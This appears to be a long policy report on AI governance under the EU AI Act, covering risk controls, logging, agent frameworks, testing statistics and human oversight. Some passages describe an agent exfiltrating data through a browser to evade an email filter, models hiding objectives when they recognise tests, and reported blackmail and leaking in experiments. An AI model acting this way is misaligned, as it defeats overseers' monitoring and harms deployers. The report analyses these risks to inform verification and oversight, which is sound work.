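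Software tends to fail the same way each time. If the hold reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet, it will pass every bad shortlist at every employer that uses the same version until someone notices. Human failures vary more. Responsibility can spread across so many teams that each can blame another, or it can fall on someone with no power to change the software. A forum can also fail because its members can't tell a good technical answer from a bad one.

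Someone with access to the settings can lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 in a minute, possibly without anyone else knowing, but changing who answers to whom usually takes a board decision, a new contract or a statute. If the head of recruitment can change the threshold on her own, she can remove the warning that the board would have used to judge her. The person who answers for a control therefore shouldn't be able to weaken it alone.

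### Design first, people last

Article 9 of the AI Act ranks measures against risk, and the ranking affects how far a provider may rely on people. Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must adopt mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

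In the hiring example, suppose the filter marks applicants down for employment gaps, and that these gaps are more common in group B. The provider could design the problem out by removing the gaps from the score. If it can't, it could mitigate the problem with the hold on shortlists. The weakest measure would be to warn recruiters in the instructions that the filter undervalues people who have taken career breaks.

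Article 9 itself seems to set at least part of the order of measures, because the phrase "risks that cannot be eliminated" makes little sense unless the provider has first tried to eliminate them. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from a German electrical engineering association that also sells consulting on the subject, disagrees. It says that Article 9 sets no priority among the measures and that standards such as EN 18228 supply it. VDE has a point about the last step, since Article 9 requires information for deployers in every case, while VDE describes information and training under the standard as a last resort. The CEN-CENELEC draft, prEN 18228, has a clause headed "Hierarchy of risk control", but the committee can still change the draft before publication, which it plans for March 2027.

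The order makes sense as engineering because removing a factor from the score affects every application, whereas a warning helps only if the recruiter reads it, remembers it and has time to act on it. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. A provider that knows recruiters spend half a minute on each application can't reasonably rely on careful review to catch errors that the design doesn't prevent.

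This approach works less smoothly for rights than for physical hazards. According to VDE, the standard extends it from medical devices to harms such as discrimination, and it is often unclear what designing out discrimination would involve. For instance, the provider might remove all information about group membership from the data. The filter could still disadvantage group B through employment gaps, and nobody could then calculate the impact ratio. Article 9 requires the provider to consider how its measures interact, which should catch a mistake like this.

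The order ranks ways of reducing a risk, and the people who come last in it are users who receive information or training. The people accountable for the whole process are outside this ranking and are needed at every step. When the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the draft standard requires it to use its own objective criteria and makes management responsible for the policy behind them. Like the Act, the draft specifies no acceptable level of risk. Its definition of acceptable risk refers to "the current values of society". Engineers can't look those values up, so a manager has to interpret them for a particular product and should expect to defend the interpretation.

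### Limits outside the model and behaviour trained into it

Technical controls also differ in how reliably they constrain the model. A developer can train a model not to do something, instruct it not to in the prompt, or build the surrounding software so that the model cannot do it. If the employer doesn't want the filter to consider age, it can instruct the model to ignore dates of birth, or it can withhold that field from the model.

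IMDA recommends limits enforced by the surrounding system, especially for higher-risk actions. An agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt, and different users may word the same rule differently. IMDA makes an exception for risks that fixed rules can't easily define, such as harmful content, which another model may detect best.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) makes a more theoretical case for limits outside the model. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, focuses on the actions AI agents take rather than the text they write. Every agent has a boundary around what it can do and another around what its rules cover, and the two rarely match. In his example, an agent can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for sensitive information but doesn't monitor the browser. The agent takes data from the database, encodes it in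 a web address and sends it out through the browser.

McCann's proof that checking behaviour cannot fully solve this problem rests on Rice's theorem. The theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Compliance with a company's policy is such a property. McCann's solution stops programs from acting directly. Each program submits its intended action as a structured request, and a gate checks whether the program has permission. The theorem doesn't limit the gate, because the gate never has to analyse the program.

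The theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's subtitle, "Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally". It rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but an employer only has to check what one agent is about to do. McCann accepts that filters get around the theorem by judging outputs one at a time. He says their problem is instead that nobody can write exact rules for what counts as harmful or private in ordinary language. The gate doesn't solve that problem either. An agent with permission to send rejection emails can send one to the best candidate, and the gate will let it through. McCann acknowledges that a system will faithfully carry out a bad policy, and that people have to judge the policy.

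In the hiring example, withholding the date of birth is a firm but narrow limit, because the year someone left school reveals roughly the same information. Training the model to disregard age wherever it appears would cover more cases, but only testing could show how reliably it works. The firm limit also helps with accountability, because somebody chose, on a particular day, which fields to withhold and can explain the choice. It is much harder to find the person who decided on a pattern that a model learned from a million old applications.

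### Logs as a mixed case

A log is a technical control, but recording an action does not prevent it. Most of a log's value comes later, when someone uses it to find out what happened and ask why.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1, deals with logging for the AI Act. It is narrower than its earlier title, which also mentioned transparency and human oversight. The provider must design the logs to help identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and to support monitoring by the provider after sale and by deployers during use. An event can be an expected change that did not happen, so a log could record that a recruiter never confirmed a rejection that needed confirmation.

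The draft's definition of traceability is close to a description of accountability. Under the AI Act, it means being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. In Bovens's terms, the logs supply facts for the explanation, and the authority can act as the forum. Rejected applicants do not appear in the definition, so they would probably depend on an authority or a court to examine the logs for them.

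Even a perfect log could leave the main question unanswered. If the hiring filter works as its vendor claims and ranks only job applicants, it passes both checks even though its impact ratio is 0.67.

How much the provider must log depends on the level of traceability, which the provider determines from the system's purpose and the hazardous situations it has identified. Under the draft, the provider first considers whether any harm from those situations could be irreversible. If it could, the provider must ensure that the logs last long enough for people to identify and attribute the harm. For a hiring filter this could take years, because each applicant sees only her own rejection and not the overall pattern. The Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. But the provider also judges whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible, and if it decides that it isn't, it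 has less to store and may have less to answer for later.

The Act links logs to named people in only one area. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must identify the individuals who verified the results. Hiring filters have no such minimum, so a log might show that version 3.2 rejected an applicant at 14:02 but not who chose the cut-off score. VDE also describes a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, that would require logs to record interventions by people and, where privacy permits, user identities. It would also require rules on who may read, write or delete the logs. These rules matter because a log is poor evidence against anyone who could have edited it.

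### Singapore's framework for agents

Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents, covers human accountability and technical controls in separate parts.

Under the part on people, an organisation should divide responsibilities among its leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, and settle obligations with outside suppliers by contract. It should also decide which actions need a person's approval, such as payments, permanent deletions and anything unusual for that agent, and then audit the approvals. Reviewers who almost never reject a proposal, or who respond very quickly, may be approving proposals without checking them.

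Under the technical controls, the organisation should give each agent only the tools and data it needs, and restrict how agents communicate with one another. Before deployment, the organisation should test whether the agent completes its tasks, follows policy and uses its tools correctly. It should then roll the agent out gradually, monitor it and review any significant changes.

The two parts overlap. The part on people recommends that the system refuse an action by default when no human supervisor is reachable, which is a technical control. The part on technical controls recommends a review process for changes, which people have to run.

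The part on people is also incomplete by Bovens's definition, because it covers who does what in much more detail than who judges them and what happens next. In one of its case studies, the professional services firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for a report-drafting system among a use case owner, a risk team, the developers and the staff who review the drafts. The owner "remains accountable", but the case study does not mention who would question the owner. IMDA also recommends tying every agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A supervising agent cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense, so the chain has to continue until it reaches a person or an organisation.

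In another of its cases, the two kinds of measure work together. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total for the bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation, blocks anything outside it and records each step in a log that the company describes as tamper-proof. The hardware cannot check whether the maximum is sensible, so if the director sets it far too high, an overpayment will go through, but the company will know whom to ask about it. The account gives no figures on how well the design has worked.

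### How one catalogue divides

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a training course for engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students. The course includes a catalogue of 119 measures, each labelled "technical", "organisational" or "both". Counting the labels gives 38 technical measures, 61 organisational ones and 20 that are both. The catalogue's headings follow the seven requirements of the EU's High-Level Expert Group, though it has nothing on the environment.

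| Requirement | Technical | Organisational | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Transparency | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Societal well-being | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 0 | 11 | 2 |

None of the 13 measures under accountability is purely technical. Two are partly technical, and they concern keeping records good enough for an audit and turning audit findings into design changes. Even under technical robustness and safety, about half of the measures involve the organisation, including safety audits and training for human moderators.

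The counts depend on how finely the catalogue splits each topic, so they can't show which kind of measure matters more. The catalogue grew out of six European use cases, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, filtering out prohibited content counts as organisational because the same entry requires someone to define what is prohibited. A log that allows outsiders to reconstruct a decision counts as technical and is listed under robustness, though it would fit equally well under accountability. Prégent and Grinbaum acknowledge that the categories overlap. They also cite logs as an example of conflicting requirements, since an audit log can improve accountability while putting privacy at risk.

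"Organisational" is a wider category than accountability. For example, training moderators is an organisational measure, but it doesn't make anyone accountable. Several entries under accountability are about defining and documenting who is responsible, which identifies the actor but not the forum or the consequences. A company could adopt all 11 organisational measures in that row and still have no one outside the team with the power to judge it.

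### What to do about a ratio of 0.67

In the hiring example, software can calculate the ratio for every shortlist, hold back the ones below 0.8, record which version of the filter produced them and compare the results with those of another version. It can also run a standard statistical test, which suggests that a gap this large would occur by luck about 3 times in 100 if applicants from both groups had the same chance of selection.

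Someone still has to decide whether that is enough evidence to act on. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.45 to 0.98, so group B is probably at a disadvantage, but the true ratio could be above 0.8. With a tenth of the applicants (6 of 20 against 3 of 15), the ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap could easily be chance. Waiting for more data would give a clearer answer, but the filter might wrongly reject more people in the meantime. Whoever will have to defend the decision should weigh one against the other.

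The software could even raise the ratio above 0.8 itself. If the employer keeps to 90 interviews, the software can replace four people from group A with four from group B. The rates become 28% and about 22.7%, and the ratio rises to 0.81. But a control that aims only for 0.8 could break the law by meeting the guideline this way. If the groups differ by race or sex, the swap may well be illegal, because the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

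Changing the criteria for everyone is safer. The employer could stop the filter from penalising employment gaps, which might raise the ratio without treating anyone differently because of their group. Whether it should depends on whether those gaps predict how well people do the job. Data on past employees may help, but if the employer rarely hired people with gaps, it will have little data on how they perform. Somebody who understands the job has to make the choice and be able to justify it to a rejected applicant or a court.

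People also choose what to measure and what counts as a bad result. The ratio for group B as a whole could hide a much lower ratio for older women in that group. The applications don't determine the right threshold, and a ratio of 0.81 does not prove that a filter is fair. The forum can also change. In April 2025 a US executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. The order would not have changed the filter's ratio of 0.67, but it made federal agencies less likely to question the employer about it. Applicants can still sue, and New York City has its own law requiring employers that use certain hiring tools to publish such ratios.

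It also matters who is accountable. X0PA, a recruitment software company whose case appears in the Singapore framework, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. It shows recruiters the reasons for each ranking and trains them to spot unusual careers that its agents may misread. This could help an individual applicant, but a recruiter who looks at one application at a time can't see a ratio calculated from 350 of them. The person accountable for the ratio needs to see the totals and have the authority to change the filter or stop using it.

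That person must also decide what to do about the 120 people in group B whom the filter has already rejected. Correcting the software helps only future applicants, unless the employer pays someone to reread the old applications.

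## Can tests show that a system meets a technical requirement?

A test can show that a system meets a requirement only if someone has first turned the requirement into a pass mark. Words such as "accurate", "robust" and "fair" are too vague to test. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its triage model, which sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent, is accurate. The hospital needs a metric, a population of patients to test on, a threshold, and a limit on how much the result may vary.

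### What a pass mark needs

The share of patients the model sorts correctly can be high even if it misses every urgent one. If 50 of every 1,000 patients are urgent, a model that calls everybody non-urgent scores 95%. Medical researchers therefore usually report sensitivity, the share of urgent patients the model catches (zero in this example), and specificity, the share of non-urgent patients it correctly leaves in the queue.

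The test population matters just as much. In an emergency department where 20% of patients are urgent, a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% would be correct for about 69% of the patients it flags as urgent. In a walk-in clinic where 2% are urgent, the same model would be correct for about 16% of the patients it flags, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

It is easy to forget to specify how much a system's results may vary, because ordinary software, unlike many AI models, gives the same output for the same input. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that standards should define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties rather than as identical outputs. A provider would fix the random seeds and software versions for a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions as they vary in real use, and report how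 much the results changed. Someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable. For example, if the threshold for sensitivity is 90% and three runs give 91%, 89% and 93%, the model passes on average but fails on one run.

Before testing whether a system is "robust", someone has to decide which disturbances count. Typing errors in a nurse's notes, a missing blood pressure reading and a new disease are all disturbances, and a model could handle one well and another badly. Testing whether a system is "fair" requires choosing between metrics that can contradict each other. If 20% of older patients and 10% of younger ones are urgent, a perfect model makes no errors in either group, but its impact ratio, the metric from the hiring example, would be 0.5. *Artificial Intelligence*, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for a draft European standard on computer vision, lists choosing metrics that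 reflect the intended use as one of the standard's benefits.

### Who sets the threshold

General standards help providers choose metrics and test methods but, like the AI Act, mostly leave the threshold to the provider. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, sets no acceptable levels of risk. Instead, it has separate processes for setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It also has a clause on testing, including tests in real-world conditions. The draft defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements, so a provider can meet this definition even if the requirements it specifies are undemanding.

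The standards on accuracy are less advanced. CEN's planned part on accuracy alone, prEN 18229-4, is "not specific to any particular sector". The German project for it began only on 4 August 2026. The German edition of CEN's draft on accuracy and robustness is dated January 2027. For security, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on acceptance criteria, adversarial testing and how much testers should assume an attacker knows.

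Sectors differ, which is the argument for leaving thresholds out of both a general standard and the Act. Bisconti and Galisai add that the tolerable error depends on the people and procedures around the model. A triage model that misses 5% of urgent patients is less dangerous if a nurse sees every patient within ten minutes.

The objection is that the provider sets its own pass mark. The AI Act requires providers to set thresholds in advance, which should stop them from lowering the thresholds after a bad result. But a provider usually knows roughly how well its model works before the formal test, and can choose a threshold just below that level. Under the draft on risk management, the provider must also take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which gives one outside reference point. A triage model that missed twice as many urgent patients as its competitors would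 be hard to defend by that standard. The comparison wouldn't help if all the products on the market were poor.

A general standard can't set the threshold because sectors differ, but that doesn't mean the provider should choose it. Bisconti and Galisai themselves want a separate profile for each sector, which would use the general test methods and add thresholds. Their profile for triage would require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at defined shares of urgent patients, and confidence scores that stay accurate across demographic groups. Sector profiles seem the right solution, but the main standards planned for the AI Act are all general. Until profiles exist, a hospital that wants a demanding threshold will have to write it into the purchase contract, which takes expertise and bargaining power it may not have.

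### What 300 clean tests show

Once there is a threshold, the number of tests limits what a result can show. Suppose the triage model handles 300 test patients without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

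Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
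| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

A model with a 1% failure rate would still pass 300 tests without a failure about one time in 20, so the 300 clean tests can't comfortably exclude that rate. The model's actual failure rate may be lower, or even zero. If one test fails, the same bound requires 473 tests instead of 299.

The bound also applies only to the population as a whole. If 15 of the 300 test patients were children, the hospital has 15 clean tests on children, and the upper bound for them is about 18%. If the provider made the 300 cases by rewording 30 originals ten times each, the results within each set may well be correlated, and in the worst case the hospital has the equivalent of 30 tests.

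Selecting among versions after testing weakens the result further. Suppose a provider builds ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, tests each on 300 fresh cases, and releases one that passes with no failures. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 40%. The test report would look the same as if the provider had built only one version and it had passed, so an auditor should ask how many versions the provider tried.

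All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the cases in use. If a hospital installs the model just before an outbreak of a new respiratory disease, the 300 clean tests will have covered a different mix of patients from the one it treats. Updates cause a similar problem, because the tests were run on the old model. The old results are still some evidence if the change was small, but the 3/n calculation cannot show how much. Repeating the full evaluation after each update can cost too much, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to distinguish between what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic tests, and which changes call for a formal reassessment.

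Test questions can also leak into the training data. A model trained on the questions and their answers may just reproduce those answers, and 300 answers produced this way are almost worthless as evidence of how it will handle the next patient. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are any good.

The reference answers used to score a test are sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known 2,500-question test of expert knowledge. All 99 had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning, and the researchers found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84%, and a model could score higher only by agreeing with some of the mistakes.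 Triage has the same problem in a milder form, because the "correct" label for a test patient is usually a doctor's judgement.

### One right answer, or the right answer every time

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's score depends on the variation the scoring method allows. Their benchmark, published by Google in November, has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers ran the questions repeatedly on 18 models and scored each model in different ways.

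On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. With four tries and credit for any success, they scored 100%. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The best scored 92.4%, and Faisal (2026) identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Weaker models did far worse, and across all 18 models the gap between the most generous score and the strictest ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

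Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets four attempts in a row right only 89% of the time. The choice of questions probably also widened the gap. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and they kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. This favours questions that models answer inconsistently, so the exam is poor evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, but much better evidence that "97% accurate" and "reliable" are different requirements.

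The choice of score for the pass mark depends on what happens to a wrong answer. If a lawyer asks a model for a draft and reads it carefully, she loses only a few minutes to a bad attempt, so the single-try score is good enough. If an agent pays invoices overnight unsupervised, the strict score is the relevant one. The type of input also matters. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. A hospital whose model reads scanned charts should therefore not rely on an average that includes many text questions.

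### Properties that a model could hide

For some properties, more tests might not help. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives the example of a hidden objective, a goal that a model pursues but conceals from its testers. A model that conceals its goal whenever it recognises a test leaves the same record as a model that has no such goal. Going from three hundred clean tests to three million wouldn't help distinguish the two, because the 3/n calculation holds only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. The paper also cites experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their situation, and could distinguish tests from real use.

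Their argument is narrower than the title suggests. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for bias, for robustness within specified bounds, and for showing that a model has some capability. They object to using such tests to prove that something is absent, such as deception or a hidden objective. This objection doesn't apply to most of what the AI Act requires of a triage model or a hiring filter.

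The best counterargument is that regulators rarely need proof that a system has no failures. Aviation authorities accept safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Medical device regulators also work with probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that people in these fields know the failure modes comparatively well, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product will meet. Nothing similar limits what people will ask a language model to do.

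Their answer is sound, but their main claim is strictly true only for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose that a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1 of every 100 tests. It would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would be substantial evidence, cutting the odds of a hidden objective to about a twentieth of what they were before. But nobody knows the real rate. It could be 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and it probably falls as models become better at recognising tests. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence against a hidden objective, but nobody can reliably quantify how strong that evidence is.

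Another reply relies on limits outside the model, such as a cap on payments, which bound a company's losses whatever the model's objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu accept this approach, known as AI control, as a complement to their own. Their claim that laws often concern the model itself is less convincing. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act do not mention hidden objectives. They require the provider to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level, and limits outside the model are one way to do that. Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws and other documents but checked only four against the original text, and they acknowledge that their ratings depend partly on what they think an independent verifier should be able to supply.

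For properties that tests can't settle, one proposal is to use evidence from inside the model. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts properties such as whether a response is deceptive. In one study, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, though less so if deception is rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, the probe will flag about 1,100 of every 100,000 responses, and only about 9% of those will be deceptive.

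The proposed pilot would combine a probe with activation patching and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Activation patching changes parts of the model's internal state to find out which components produce the behaviour. The comparison would show whether the relevant structure appeared during safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the analysis in secure hardware and publish the result even if the repetition failed. The verifier or another independent body would also set minimum scores, which the provider could not negotiate down. This is a better way to set minimum scores than the one in the European drafts.

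However, probes also need to be tested. Researchers build and check them with staged examples of deception, and a probe that works on those examples might miss an objective that nobody thought to stage. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe can give reproducible results without tracking the property that matters, and that a developer could train a model to satisfy it. Model size also limits what can be tested. They think that probes can run in secure hardware today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of analyses is not yet feasible for models above about 400 billion. If the pilot fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims that developers are asked to substantiate.

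They say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators using only behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release over the next two or three years. The evidence they cite on the other side is so far encouraging but limited. In a blind exercise, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did better at finding a planted objective than a team without access to the data, but those teams had access that outside verifiers do not normally get.

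### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof covers every input in a stated range, so it does not rely on sampling. Proving properties of software, known as formal verification, used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

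The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that the program handles every possible input safely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 100 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

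The proofs from Anthropic's work on verifying existing software with AI are about 180 million lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Nobody will read them or needs to, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models, since a model that writes nonsense just has to try again. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one that could make libexpat, a widely used library, write past the end of a block of memory on certain inputs.

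The guarantee depends on the specification and on the model of the machine. These proofs cover the researchers' mathematical descriptions of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, so they don't rule out a flaw in the physical chip or an error in the descriptions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the general point in *The proof is in the spec* with the example of an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalise the code of one of the company's products and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer sells verification services, agree that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the code to be correct. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove, which Kleppmann also expected a year ago.

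The requirement that a program never crash is unusually easy to specify because it means the same thing for almost every program. Many other faults break rules that nobody has written down. For example, a program could be proven never to crash and still sort emergency patients alphabetically instead of by urgency. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

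Almost every property of interest in a triage model lacks a formal definition. Proving that the model always recognises urgent patients, for example, would require a definition of "urgent" that applies to any combination of symptoms, notes and test results. If the hospital had such a definition, it could program it directly and wouldn't need to train a model. The usual substitute is a set of cases labelled by doctors, but matching those labels doesn't prove that the model will be right about other patients. A model that is better at writing proofs wouldn't solve this problem, because the definition would still be missing.

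Proof is still useful for the software around the model. The hospital's supplier could prove that the software never discharges a patient without a doctor's signature, whatever the model outputs, because "signature" and "discharge" have exact meanings in the software. Proof can also establish narrow properties of the model itself. For small neural networks, researchers can prove that the output stays the same if the input changes by less than a stated amount. This is a precise form of robustness, but it does not establish accuracy. If the network wrongly ranks a patient as non-urgent, it will make the same mistake with every patient whose readings differ by less than that amount.

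## Can the person assigned to oversee a system correct it?

Testing misses some errors in almost any AI system, and the EU's AI Act relies partly on a person to catch them while the system is in use. Whether that person improves the results depends on how many errors they catch and how often they overturn correct decisions. Usually, one person checks a long run of mostly correct outputs, and most of the evidence on this arrangement is discouraging. People seem to do better when they have fewer cases to check and have information the system lacks.

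### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a caseworker oversees AI software that recommends whether a city's benefits office should approve or refuse each claim for housing benefit. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the software's provider must enable her to do. She must be able to interpret the software's output correctly and understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. For any claim, she must be able to decide not to use the software, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong.

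All of this makes correction possible but does not ensure it. Article 14 requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee, but it does not specify what share of errors the caseworker must catch. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. The article itself requires only awareness of that bias, which is much easier to provide and might take only a line in the manual.

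The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the benefits office, the provider might build in a screen that shows which payslip the software read, and the deployer might limit how many claims one caseworker reviews in a day. Article 26 separately requires the deployer to assign competent people with enough authority.

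Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, but its causes don't fit this division of responsibility very well, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The caseworker may miss an error because the provider built a screen that hides the payslip, or because her manager gives her 90 seconds per claim, which the provider may never learn about.

Overseeing a system is also different from taking part in each of its decisions. The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets this as requiring a human inside the decision process, whereas an overseer under Article 14 of the EU AI Act can intervene without taking part in every case. The paper adds that this kind of oversight may protect people better. A caseworker who clicks "confirm"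 300 times a day takes part in every decision but may correct fewer than a colleague who investigates ten.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the uses where a false match could do the most damage.

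### The draft standard

CEN has moved human oversight from its draft on logging to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The German edition appeared in August 2026, and comments closed on 7 October. Following the draft does not yet give a presumption of conformity.

CEN's draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In the benefits office, retrospective review could mean rereading a sample of last week's refusals, but by then a tenant may have missed the rent. An alert could hold back a claim with an implausible income figure, but it would catch only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated. Continuous monitoring could mean watching the refusal rate through the day, which might reveal a broken data feed within an hour but would almost never reveal a single wrong decision.

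A separate clause deals with reaction time. If the software sends refusal letters at midnight and the caseworker starts at nine, she can't override a refusal before it takes effect, even if the provider has built in an override function. The draft also has clauses on overload and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a hypothetical smart insulin pump in which a sensor fault leads the system to propose a wrong dose, with no doctor checking it. If a pump adjusts doses every few minutes, no doctor could check them all in real time, so someone has to set a maximum dose beforehand and review the records later.

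AI agents raise the same problem when they act faster than anyone can follow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people should therefore try to foresee harmful actions as well as react to them, and that Article 14 could require providers to design for this if reacting alone isn't effective. It is less clear who would foresee these actions, because knowledge of the agent and of the work it is used for is split between the provider and the deployer.

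The draft treats disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state as separate functions. The caseworker disregards a recommendation when she decides the claim on her own reading of the file. She overrides it when she replaces a refusal with an approval before the letter goes out, and reverses it when she withdraws a refusal already sent. Reversal is usually the hardest to build, since the software may have passed the refusal to the rent and tax offices. The safe state also needs thought, because stopping the software could do more harm than the fault if it stops all payments. A better design would keep paying existing claimants and send new claims to staff.

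The clause on testing for automation bias may matter more than all the override buttons, but it and the clause on awareness together take up less than a page of the draft. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests and warns that a checklist, though easy to apply, may not reduce the actual risks. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a system has an override button, but finding out whether caseworkers press it at the right moments takes an experiment.

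*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for a hiring system, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can correct parsing errors or adjust rankings. These are good questions, but a provider could answer nearly all of them with documentation alone. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, goes further by treating human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation.

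### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Doubts about human oversight predate the Act. Ben Green's 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

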